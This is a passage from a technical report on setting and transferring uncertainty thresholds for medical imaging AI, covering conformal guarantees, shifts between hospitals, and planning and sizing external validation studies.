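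Coverage also doesn't determine how many predictions staff can accept. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and staff accept a prediction only when the set contains a single label. Suppose also that coverage is 90% and 40% of the sets contain both labels. Those sets always include the correct label, so the 10% of sets that miss it are all among the other 60%, and one accepted prediction in six is wrong. Zwart (2026) shows in *Conformal Tradeoffs* that cut-offs with similar coverage can lead to quite different shares of accepted cases and errors, and therefore measures these shares on separate patients.

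### Guarantees for the threshold in use

Conformal risk control limits accepted failures as a share of all patients. Like split conformal prediction, it guarantees its limit only on average over many calibration groups. With a 5% limit and 24 patients, the threshold goes just below the failure with the lowest uncertainty, and the average risk is at most 4%. But if more than 5% of the model's outlines fail, there is a 0.95²⁴, or 29%, chance that the threshold from one particular group accepts failures in more than 5% of patients.

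Several methods give a result for the one threshold that the hospital will use, rather than an average across possible thresholds. The developers choose a target and how confident they need to be that the threshold meets it.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that with 100 cases and a 90% target, about 46% of ordinary conformal cut-offs have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have a coverage below 86%. Their method, developed for engineering models such as those that predict air pressure on an aircraft, uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest-ranked score that reaches the target with the required confidence. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, that is the 96th of 100 scores instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage from 90% to 95% but widens the prediction intervals.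 Users can narrow them by lowering the required coverage or the confidence.

Zwart applies the same correction to classifiers with two labels and calculates a separate cut-off for each label, so the correction depends on the number of patients with that label. If a hospital has 24 patients and only seven have the disease, even a 90% cut-off does not exist for the diseased group, because it requires at least nine patients.

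Risk-controlling prediction sets, a method from 2021, apply to other kinds of error, provided that the error never falls as the threshold loosens. One such error is the share of all patients whose failed predictions are accepted. The software calculates an upper confidence limit on the error at each threshold, then chooses the loosest threshold that keeps this limit within the target.

The failure rate among accepted outlines goes up and down as the threshold loosens, so controlling it requires a different method. Learn-then-Test treats every candidate threshold as unsafe until a statistical test on the threshold-setting patients rejects that assumption, and it corrects for the number of thresholds tested. Kladny and colleagues say their criticism does not generally apply to either method.

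The price is a stricter threshold, and below a certain group size there is none. With 24 patients and no accepted failures, the 90% upper limit on the share of accepted failures is 1 − 0.1^(1/24), or 9.1%. A 10% limit is therefore possible in the running example, but staff would accept ten outlines and review the other 14. No threshold meets a 5% limit, so staff would have to review everything. At least 45 patients are necessary, with no accepted failure among them:

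| Limit on accepted failures, as a share of all patients | 90% confidence, no accepted failures | 90% confidence, one accepted failure | 95% confidence, no accepted failures | 95% confidence, one accepted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 patients | 38 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 114 | 194 | 149 | 236 |

Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees with a stated confidence informative only for very large groups. The table is a little more encouraging, since many single-hospital studies could set aside 45 or 59 patients. But with a group of the minimum size, no failure can be accepted, so the threshold has to be below the lowest uncertainty score among the failures. If the score ranks outlines poorly, most of the good outlines will also be above the threshold.

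A stricter guarantee on the flag rate moves the threshold the other way. To be 90% confident that staff will flag at most 10% of patients, the developers would have to use the highest of the 24 scores as the threshold. Staff would then flag 4% of patients on average and accept almost every failure. Developers should therefore say which quantity their guarantee limits.

All these guarantees assume that future patients are like those in the threshold-setting group. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) measures how far the coverage departs from the Beta distribution when the data change.

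### Thresholds from 24 patients in a brain MRI study

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, set thresholds on 24 patients and tested them on 312 others. They compared four methods that learn what healthy brains look like and mark abnormal tissue in scans of patients with brain tumours. Each method gives every voxel an anomaly score, and voxels that score above the threshold count as tumour. The score measures abnormality, not uncertainty, but the arithmetic of setting a threshold is the same. A scan counted as a bad result if the method marked more than 20 cm³ of tissue outside the tumour.

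The first rule, a common one, kept the average volume of wrongly marked tissue in the 24 patients at or below 20 cm³. In the test patients, the average was also below 20 cm³ for all four methods. But between 16% and 30% of patients were over the limit, and a few had very large errors, up to 604 cm³.

They then applied conformal risk control, aiming for at most 10% of patients to exceed 20 cm³, and risk-controlling prediction sets, aiming for the same limit with 90% confidence. The table gives the results for the three strongest methods.

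| Rule for the threshold | Test patients over 20 cm³ | Mean Dice, REFLECT | Mean Dice, UCCD | Mean Dice, cDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume at most 20 cm³ | 16% to 30% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Conformal risk control, 10% | 3% to 10% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, 10% at 90% confidence | About 1% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With 24 patients, the last rule allows no patient over the limit, so the patient with the most persistent errors sets the threshold for everyone. This made the method useless for REFLECT. A 5% limit at 90% confidence had no solution because it requires at least 45 patients.

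Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also checked the Beta distribution directly. They drew 1,000 random groups of 24 from the 312 test patients, set a threshold on each group by conformal risk control, and measured the share of the remaining patients who were over the limit. The Beta(2, 23) distribution predicts that this share will be at or below 10% for 70.8% of groups, and the observed figure was 69.5% to 71.2%, depending on the method. The predicted 97.5th percentile of the share was 21.1%, and the observed values ranged from 20.5% to 22.2%. About three groups in ten gave a threshold that missed its target, even though the average share across all groups was close to 8%.

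A poorly placed threshold can also distort a comparison between models. With thresholds set on the 24 patients, UCCD had a mean Dice 0.020 higher than cDDPM, with a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.029. The researchers then adjusted each threshold until the method wrongly marked an average of 20 cm³ in the test patients. This compares the methods at the same average false-positive volume, but a hospital could not do it in practice because it requires the test labels. The difference became −0.001, with an interval of −0.012 to 0.009.

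They call the change in a method's mean Dice between these two thresholds its threshold-transfer gap. For methods A and B, an exact identity links the two comparisons:

difference at the original thresholds = difference at equal volume − (gap of A − gap of B)

The gap was 0.002 for UCCD and 0.023 for cDDPM, so the identity gives −0.001 − (0.002 − 0.023) = 0.020, which is all of UCCD's apparent advantage. Each gap is the difference between the intended and actual volumes, multiplied by the slope of the curve that relates Dice to volume. UCCD marked 18.9 cm³ on average, close to the intended 20 cm³, while cDDPM marked only 12.9 cm³. With a looser threshold, cDDPM would have marked more tumour and scored about as well as UCCD. A mismatch has little effect on Dice where the curve is flat. For example, with a limit of 40 cm³, UCCD marked 31.8 cm³, but its gap was only −0.001.

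The researchers acknowledge that the interval around UCCD's advantage leaves out the uncertainty from setting the thresholds on 24 patients. Using the same 24 patients to choose training data was also unreliable. When the researchers resampled the patients and picked the best of five training sets for REFLECT each time, no set was best in more than 38% of the samples.

The 24 patients and the 312 test patients came from a random split of one public collection, so a change of hospital cannot explain any of these mismatches.

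## Why a threshold fails at another hospital

In the brain MRI study, about three in ten thresholds missed their target by chance alone. Moving to another hospital adds systematic error to this random error. A threshold works only if a given uncertainty score still corresponds to about the same chance of failure as when the developers set it. Different scanners, patients and experts can all change this relationship, and staff can't always tell when it has changed.

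### All the scores move

Suppose uncertainty scores at the invented hospital are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.20 for correct predictions, a mean of 0.30 for wrong ones and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The developers set the threshold at 0.282. This is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for correct predictions, so staff flag 5% of them. It is 0.36 standard deviations below the mean for wrong predictions, so staff flag 64% of those. The uncertainty score's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, is 0.92.

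A second hospital adopts the model and its threshold, but the hospital's scanner processes images differently, so every score is 0.05 lower. At a third hospital, every score is 0.05 higher. The table uses an assumed error rate of one in ten predictions at each hospital.

| Hospital | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | All predictions flagged | Failure rate among accepted | AUROC |
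|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 5% | 11% | 4.0% | 0.92 |
| Second, scores 0.05 lower | 26% | 0.4% | 3% | 7.6% | 0.92 |
| Third, scores 0.05 higher | 91% | 26% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.92 |

The AUROC is the same at every hospital because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Staff at the second hospital have less to review and might take that as good news, although the failure rate among accepted predictions has nearly doubled. Staff at the third review three times as many cases as staff at the first. Both hospitals could notice the change without labels by comparing their share of flagged predictions with the first hospital's 11%.

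In practice, scores rarely all shift by the same amount. Zenk and colleagues tested their prostate networks on scans from other institutions, some of which had used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed in the rectum that no training scan had included. The outlines on these scans were often very poor, but the networks also tended to disagree with one another, so the failure could still be detected from their agreement score. Unfamiliar scans do not always cause disagreement, because networks trained on the same patients can confidently make the same mistake, as happened on the kidney scan described earlier.

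### The disease is more or less common

Suppose a model misses 28% of patients with a disease and wrongly reports it in 8% of patients without it. In a screening clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the model is wrong for 10% of patients (0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8%). In a referral hospital where 60% have it, the model is wrong for 20%.

Suppose also that the uncertainty scores of correct and wrong predictions keep the distributions they had at the first hospital. Staff at the referral hospital then still flag 64% of wrong predictions and 5% of correct ones. But there are twice as many wrong predictions, so the failure rate among accepted predictions rises from 4.0% to 8.6%, and the share flagged rises from 11% to 17%. A developer's promise of "at most 5% failures among accepted predictions" would no longer hold, even though neither the model nor the two score distributions had changed.

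In practice the uncertainty scores would probably also change, because missed disease and false alarms tend to score differently. Small tumours that the network confidently misses have low scores, so a hospital with more of them will flag a smaller share of its failures.

### Experts label differently

The uncertainty score depends on the scan and the network, but whether a prediction counts as a failure also depends on the expert who supplies the reference. Suppose the model's outline covers 100 pixels. An expert at the first hospital also outlines 100 pixels, 80 of them the same, so the Dice is 0.80. Experts at the second hospital include a wider margin around the organ, so their outline covers 160 pixels. It shares 90 with the model's, and the Dice is 180/260 = 0.69. The model's outline now fails the 0.7 standard, but its uncertainty score is identical, so the share of flagged predictions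 doesn't reflect the new failure.

Zenk and colleagues suspect this kind of difference in their COVID-19 scans. On a subset from another institution, the networks found most of the lung damage but had fairly low Dice scores.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that checks AI-written summaries of medical documents by showing clinicians the sentences of the original that are probably important and probably missing from the summary. The researchers set its thresholds so that it would miss, on average, at most 15% of a document's important omissions. They then applied the same thresholds to 15 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, which two clinicians had labelled independently. The system missed 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. With only 15 documents both figures are imprecise, but the documents, summaries and thresholds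 were identical, so the whole difference comes from what each clinician considered an important omission.

### The link between uncertainty and error changes

A threshold can also fail because a given increase in uncertainty no longer means the same loss of quality. Hoebel, Bridge and colleagues (2022), in *Do I know this?*, trained networks to outline the optic disc in photographs of the retina and tumours in brain MRI. They kept people with glaucoma out of development for the first task and people with low-grade tumours out for the second, and used each group as an extra test set.

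The outlines were slightly worse in the left-out groups, but the correlation between uncertainty and Dice did not change. Even so, two quality checks based on uncertainty did not perform equally well in the two tasks. The researchers traced the failures largely to differences in the strength of the relation between uncertainty and Dice among the training patients, the ordinary test patients and the left-out patients. They measured this strength with a new statistic, the empirical strength distribution.

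An uncertainty threshold can fail at another hospital even when the correlation between uncertainty and Dice stays the same, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not the line's slope. Suppose Dice equals 1 − 2u at one hospital, where u is the uncertainty score, and 1 − 4u at another. The correlation is −1 at both. To get a Dice of at least 0.7, developers at the first hospital would set the threshold at u = 0.15. Staff using that threshold at the second hospital would accept outlines with a Dice as low as 0.4.

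Hoebel and colleagues concluded that uncertainty-based checks can be stable under small shifts. Their patients differed in disease rather than in hospital, so the study does not show how large a shift such checks tolerate at another hospital. They advise developers to check how strong the relation is in all the data they have, including shifted data where possible.

### Chest X-rays at three sites

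In the largest of these studies, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured what happens to decision thresholds when a model is moved to another hospital. They used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train DenseNet-121, a conventional image network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

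For each finding, they chose the decision threshold that gave the best F1 score on 13,795 NIH validation X-rays. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. To reduce the effect of chance, they used the median of the best thresholds from 25 bootstrap samples. They applied these thresholds unchanged at the other sites.

Outside NIH, the models mostly kept their ability to rank images with a finding above those without it. On the eight findings that Stanford also labelled, DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824, and the transformer's from 0.844 to 0.803. On the ten findings the researchers could compare in Hanoi, DenseNet's average rose from 0.829 to 0.893, and the transformer's from 0.817 to 0.886. They think cleaner labels may explain the rise, since software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, while panels of five radiologists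 labelled the Hanoi images.

Sensitivity at the transferred thresholds changed much more, in both directions:

| Finding | Network | New site | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
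| Fibrosis (scarring) | ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

DenseNet detected edema in one of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed it, and the transformer detected none. The Wilson interval for one in 121 runs from 0.1% to 4.5%, so the sample size cannot explain the drop in sensitivity. Yet the AUROC for edema at Stanford was 0.83 for DenseNet and 0.76 for the transformer.

Edema was much more common at Stanford, where it appeared in 17% of X-rays compared with 2% at NIH. But frequency alone doesn't affect sensitivity, which counts only patients who have the condition, so the scores of those patients must have been lower. If scores were roughly normal with the same spread at both sites, the drop in sensitivity from 0.424 to 0.008 means that edema patients' scores fell by about 2.2 standard deviations relative to the threshold. Patients without edema very probably scored lower too, since otherwise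 the AUROC could not have stayed at 0.83. The second hospital in the worked example has the same kind of shift, but a smaller one.

Chapagai and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but several differences between the datasets could have contributed. At Stanford, 84% of X-rays with a recorded view were front-to-back, compared with 38% at NIH. Portable machines usually take this view of patients who cannot stand. The median age was 62 at Stanford and 48 at NIH. Stanford radiologists may also have labelled milder edema than the NIH reports mentioned. The validation set was large enough that chance in setting the thresholds is an unlikely explanation.

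### An error detector with its sign reversed

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether software could warn of individual errors at a new hospital. Many systems display a saliency map beside each prediction. This heat map shows which image regions contributed most to the prediction and is meant to help readers notice when the model relied on the wrong place. The researchers calculated each map's enrichment, which is the share of the heat that falls inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map with evenly spread heat has an enrichment of 1.

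Their error detector used logistic regression to predict whether a positive result was correct. It combined enrichment with the margin (the distance between the network's output and the decision threshold) and the difference between the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the detector on 3,080 NIH patients and tested it on another 3,081 NIH patients and at the other sites.

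For DenseNet, the weight on enrichment fitted on the NIH data was −0.071, so a more concentrated heat map counted slightly against a result. In Hanoi, concentrated maps tended to accompany correct results, and refitting the detector there gave a weight of +0.348. With the NIH weight, including enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.032). The loss was small because the weight was small. With the Hanoi weight, including enrichment raised the AUROC by only 0.009, and the interval included zero.

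Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. With all findings pooled, the AUROC of enrichment for separating correct from wrong positive results was 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. Within single findings, the median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance.

Pooling findings can make the same heat-map feature more common among errors at one hospital and among correct results at another. In an invented example, a model reports two findings, A and B. Heat maps are always concentrated for A and always diffuse for B, so within each finding they give no information about correctness. At the first hospital, 30 of 100 positive results are correct for A and 50 of 100 for B. Concentrated maps are therefore more common among errors, and the pooled AUROC for identifying correct results from concentration is 0.40. At the second hospital, 60 of 100 are correct for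 A and 40 of 100 for B, so the pooled AUROC is 0.60. The same thing can happen to an uncertainty score that developers pool over several organs or diseases, which is another reason for organ-specific thresholds like those of Yan and colleagues.

The margin was a more dependable signal. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong positive results was between 0.61 and 0.69 for both networks at every site. When the researchers kept the half of the positive results with the largest margins, the share of false positives fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. In Hanoi it fell from 56.6% to 42.1% for DenseNet. They selected the top half separately at each site, so this result is evidence that the ranking transferred, but it does not test a fixed cut-off on the margin.

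### Studies in which the ranking survived

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) found that the ranking by uncertainty held up while segmentation got worse. The model outlined blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Maganti trained it on 16 images from one public collection, set thresholds on four more and tested it on another 20. The external tests used two other collections, with 20 and 28 images, and the larger one contained photographs of children.

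The mean Dice fell from 0.791 in the original collection to 0.727 and 0.726 in the external ones. The AUROC of uncertainty for separating wrong pixels from correct ones hardly changed, at 0.850, 0.846 and 0.835. Maganti attributes this to the network making its additional errors in regions where it is also more uncertain, such as those with unfamiliar vessel widths.

The result is about pixels, and most errors in this task occur at vessel edges and on thin vessels. Those places are uncertain in any photograph, so the ranking carries over fairly easily. A good ranking of pixels also doesn't show that badly outlined images get higher uncertainty scores than well outlined ones, which a clinic needs to accept or flag whole images. Maganti's figures also vary between experiments. With 30 dropout runs on the original collection, the AUROC is 0.722 in one comparison and 0.838 in another, so the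 test could not have detected a modest decline.

When Maganti artificially degraded the original images, the ranking did get worse. Mild noise and blur reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517 and the AUROC of uncertainty from 0.765 to 0.648. A rule that flags the most uncertain pixels in each image lowered the error rate among accepted pixels by 45.6% on clean images, but by only 7.9% on the mildly degraded ones.

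Maganti does not test whether the thresholds transfer. The study kept the thresholds from the four images unchanged, but it reports neither the share of pixels flagged nor the share of errors caught in the external collections. Maganti calls the external results conservative, reasoning that new thresholds would probably improve them. But the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so new thresholds could not have changed it.

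The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues covers more organs and several kinds of shift. They trained heart networks on scans from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on scans from that manufacturer and three others. For the prostate and COVID-19, they added test scans from institutions that had supplied no training data. For brain tumours, they trained mostly on high-grade tumours and made half of the test set low-grade, which is often harder to outline. The median Dice was usually around 0.9 on patients from the training source. Performance fell clearly on average after a shift, though the networks still outlined some shifted scans well.

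Ranking the outlines by how well the ensemble's networks agreed was close to optimal on every collection. The researchers scored each ranking by accepting outlines from the most to the least certain and averaging 1 − Dice among those accepted, over all possible thresholds. The best method could score more than 0.1 better than a simple one, the average pixel uncertainty of a single network. A difference of 0.1 in this score is equivalent to 0.1 in mean Dice.

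Each test set combined ordinary scans with shifted ones, except the kidney tumour set, which contained no deliberate shift. To rank such a mixture well, a score has to mean roughly the same thing in both groups, so good ranking on it is somewhat stronger evidence for transfer than good ranking within each hospital. But the benchmark averaged over all thresholds, so it did not test setting one before seeing the new patients, as a hospital has to do.

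Zenk and colleagues also found that detecting unfamiliar scans is a different task from detecting bad outlines. One method measured how far a scan's features, as computed by the network, lay from those of the training scans. It was the best on most collections at detecting scans from a different source, but it was not among the best at detecting bad outlines. Every scan at a new hospital comes from a different source, but the network may still outline most of them well.

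### Studies in which the threshold still helped

*Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues, 2022) applied a fixed uncertainty threshold to patients from other hospitals, with good results. The study trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. The largest training set had 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of data from many hospitals.

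The software cut each slide into tiles and ran the network on each tile 30 times with dropout. The standard deviation of the 30 predictions was the tile's uncertainty. The researchers used Youden's index to choose one uncertainty threshold for tiles and another for slides, with nested cross-validation within the training data. The software ignored tiles above the first threshold, averaged the predictions of the rest to get the slide's prediction, and accepted it if those tiles' average uncertainty was below the second threshold.

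| External test | Patients | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, accepted patients | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, accepted patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, a collection from several institutions | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These results are strong. Even the perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is informative, because predictions were accepted for at least 70.9% of the 186 patients. With no errors among those predictions, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 2%.

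The workload was less predictable because the share of patients with accepted predictions varied across networks trained on different numbers of slides, from 66% to 100% in CPTAC and from 70.9% to 94.6% at the Mayo Clinic. In cross-validation, the threshold also did not help when one cancer was ten times as common as the other. The largest such experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer, so Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides was responsible.

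They also applied the lung model to 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so either answer would be wrong. The threshold flagged 78.5% of them as uncertain, but the other 862 got a confident wrong diagnosis.

This study and the edema result are compatible, because it is much easier for a threshold to improve accuracy than to maintain a promised error rate. In the worked example, scores at the second hospital are 0.05 lower and 7.6% of accepted predictions are wrong. The threshold still helps, since 10% of all predictions there are wrong, but the error rate among accepted predictions is nearly twice the 4.0% measured at the first hospital. Any threshold gives some improvement as long as the ranking holds and some predictions lie on each side of it. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee's threshold-transfer gap measures how much Dice is lost when the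 threshold is misplaced.

Bedi and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set the omission thresholds for their summary checker, with 95% confidence that at most 15% of important omissions would go unshown. They set thresholds on each of five sets of documents, including radiology reports, records of hospital stays and biomedical research articles, and applied them to the other four. The share of unshown omissions stayed within 15% in 19 of these 20 transfers. It was 15.5% in the other, when they applied thresholds from a set of private discharge summaries to records of hospital stays.

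The researchers attribute this success to a safety margin. On the documents used to set the thresholds, the system left 2.1% to 10.3% of omissions unshown, well below the limit, because Learn-then-Test requires more than an average guarantee. With thresholds from the radiology reports, the system left 10.4% of omissions unshown in the doctor-patient conversations. This was twice the 5.2% with the conversations' own thresholds, but still below the limit.

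The checker's other part flags unsupported statements in the summary. Its threshold came from conformal risk control, which limits the risk only on average. The limit was again 15%, but it applied to the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement that the system had not flagged. When the researchers set the threshold on short discharge documents and used it on long ones, the share was 17.5%, above the limit, compared with 12.7% when both groups had the same mix of lengths. Longer documents give more opportunities for error, so length has much the same effect here as disease frequency has in a clinic.

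Bedi and colleagues do not recommend relying on the margin, because transferred thresholds made clinicians' review less efficient and the formal guarantee no longer applied. They advise setting thresholds again for each new kind of document.

In the worked example, suppose the developers want at most 5% failures among accepted predictions. A threshold of 0.282 keeps failures within that limit until scores at the next hospital are 0.013 lower, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A stricter threshold of 0.25 does so until scores are 0.045 lower, but staff at the first hospital then flag 23% of predictions instead of 11%. Even the stricter threshold would exceed the limit after a drop like the one in the edema scores. That drop was about 2.2 standard deviations, which would be 0.11 on this scale, more than twice 0.045.

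## Designing and reading an external test

A hospital can't tell from its own patients whether a threshold will work elsewhere, as the chest X-ray thresholds that missed almost all edema at Stanford show. An external test can show whether it does, provided the developers plan the test before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the hospitals, measures or cut-offs that make the model look best, and readers can't tell that they did.

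### Planning the test

Suppose the invented hospital wants to offer its organ-outlining model to other hospitals. Its developers should work in this order:

1. Fix the intended use. They write down which patients and scanners the model is for, and what staff will do with accepted and flagged outlines.
2. Freeze the network's weights, the preprocessing (including any means used for rescaling) and every threshold. If they change a threshold later, they have a new system to test.
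3. Choose sites that differ from the first hospital in the ways that the places of use will. Five university hospitals are a poor test for a model meant for small district hospitals.
4. Agree on the reference standard, which covers who draws the reference outlines, under what instructions, and how they settle disagreements. These experts should not see the model's output.
5. Name the primary measures.
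6. Calculate how many patients each measure needs.
7. Report every site separately, including the patients they excluded and why.

The choice of expert can affect a model's test score more than the choice of hospital. *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting* (Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of networks developed to outline lung tumours. The median Dice was 0.83 on 136 patients from the Harvard hospitals that had supplied part of the training data, with outlines by the same expert. It was 0.70 on 387 patients from the same hospitals with outlines by other experts, and 0.71 on patients from a clinical trial at 185 institutions. Almost the whole drop appeared within the Harvard hospitals, although the two groups there may have differed in other ways too. Developers can check for the effect of the expert by having two experts outline some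 of the same patients at each site. Readers can then compare the model's agreement with an expert to the experts' agreement with each other.

For a classifier, the primary measures should be discrimination (usually the AUROC), calibration, sensitivity and specificity at the frozen decision threshold, the share of patients flagged, and the failure rate among accepted predictions. For outlines, the mean Dice score and the share of outlines below the quality standard replace discrimination, calibration, sensitivity and specificity.

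A single performance measure can miss a failure. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, describes a network whose sensitivity was 85% in its internal test and 86% in a new group of older trauma patients, while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If 10% of patients had the condition, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, would fall from 61% to 24%. Van Calster and colleagues consider this value more clinically relevant than sensitivity because a clinician knows the model's result but not yet the outcome. They also warn that measures computed at one decision threshold are "improper", which means that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. Developers therefore need to report calibration as well.

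### Later patients, other sites and other settings

Developers can test a model on later patients at the first hospital (temporal validation), at another site of the same kind, such as a second radiotherapy department, or in another setting, where the purpose of the scan or the type of patient differs. For example, Hosny and colleagues trained networks on radiotherapy scans, and the networks had a median Dice of 0.68 on diagnostic scans.

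Reviewers disagree about which of these tests count as external. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, a 2026 review of models for knee replacement patients, includes a test on later patients among the three external validations it lists. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) excludes such tests and requires a geographically distinct hospital. Brak and colleagues recommend that every study state its level of validation, because testing on a second public dataset and testing in several clinics provide different levels of evidence.

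Even a test at a different hospital may provide little evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. Rockenschaub and colleagues found 84 studies that externally tested intensive care models, and 36 of them used only MIMIC and eICU, two public US datasets. A model that performs well on both may still fail in a hospital outside the US.

### How many patients

The sample size depends on how precisely the developers want to know each measure. For a proportion p and a margin of error d, the textbook formula is

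n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If developers expect a sensitivity of 0.90 and want to know it to within 0.05, they need 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139, patients with the condition. Anglin's figure of 145 for the same target comes from a slightly more cautious method. If 10% of patients have the condition, the developers need about 1,390 patients in total. A sample of that size will include 139 patients with the condition only on average, so they should plan for a somewhat larger sample or keep recruiting until they have enough patients with the condition.

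Developers can save effort by including a higher proportion of patients with the condition than occurs normally. Sensitivity and specificity remain valid if the selected patients with and without the condition are typical of those groups. But developers have to reweight the share of patients flagged and the failure rate among accepted predictions to the real disease frequency before those figures describe ordinary practice.

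*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used sample size criteria for testing models that predict a yes/no outcome. Researchers calculate how many patients they need to estimate each of calibration, discrimination and clinical utility precisely, then use the largest number.

The first calibration criterion concerns the observed/expected ratio, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number the model predicted. It is 1 when the two agree. For EuroSCORE at the end of the study period, it was 2.8/7.6, or 0.37. If φ is the proportion of patients with the outcome, the number of patients needed is

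N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

SE is the standard error of the log of the ratio. An SE of 0.051 gives a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 1.11 around a ratio of 1. With φ = 0.10, N is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.0026), or 3,461 patients.

Another criterion concerns the calibration slope and requires researchers to assume how widely the model's predicted risks will vary. Net benefit measures clinical utility as the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The decision threshold determines the weight, so at ADNEX's 10% threshold, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

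The criterion for discrimination concerns the C-statistic, which is the same as the AUROC for yes/no outcomes. Its standard error depends on N in a complicated way, and Riley and colleagues had considered it impossible to rearrange the formula to give N directly. Their software instead tries one value of N after another. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, showed that a direct solution exists:

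N = (Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ))) / 4

A = C(1 − C) / (SE² × φ(1 − φ))

δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C)

Suppose the developers expect a C-statistic of 0.85, 10% of patients have the outcome, and they want an interval 0.10 wide, which requires an SE of 0.02551. Then A is 2,177, δ is 0.590 and N is 644. In cases like this, the term 16A(1 − δ) adds only a patient or two, so N ≈ Aδ/2 is good enough for a quick check.

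Shah and colleagues used algebra software and AI chatbots to derive seven equivalent versions of the direct solution. Some of the chatbots' answers in July 2025 were wrong, so the researchers checked each one by substituting numbers. The correct versions matched the search method for all five of Riley and colleagues' worked examples. For a C-statistic of 0.70 and an outcome in 10% of patients, both methods give a sample size of 1,154. The direct solution is at least 148,000 times faster, but this matters only to someone running the calculation many thousands of times.

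The table applies these formulas to a classifier for a condition that affects 10% of patients. The figures for flagged and accepted predictions come from the first hospital in the earlier example of shifted scores.

| Measure | Expected value | Precision wanted | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | Interval 0.10 wide | 644 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | ±0.05 | 1,390 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 3,461 |
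| Share flagged | 11% | ±3 percentage points | 418 |
| Failure rate among accepted | 4% | ±2 percentage points | 415 |

An external test needs far more patients when the outcome is rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* uses Riley and colleagues' method to calculate how many patients it would take to test a future model for ovarian cancer surgery. If the model's expected AUROC is 0.8, the test would need 385 patients for a complication that affects half of them, 1,538 for one that affects a fifth, and 18,839 for death, which affects 2%.

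*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends an older, simpler rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. In the table's example, 200 would be more than enough for the AUROC, which needs only 64, and for the sensitivity, but too few for the observed/expected ratio, which needs about 346. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found sample sizes based on simulation more reliable than rules of thumb.

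The size of the network does not enter into any of these formulas. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) explains that the model's complexity is irrelevant because an external test does not involve fitting the model. A network with millions of weights therefore needs no more test patients than a regression with five predictors.

These totals are for one population. If the developers spread 1,390 patients over five hospitals, each hospital would have about 28 patients with the condition. If the model detected 25 of them at one hospital, the Wilson interval for sensitivity there would run from 0.73 to 0.96. To measure sensitivity to within 0.05 at each hospital, they would need nearly 7,000 patients in total.

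### Reading results from several sites

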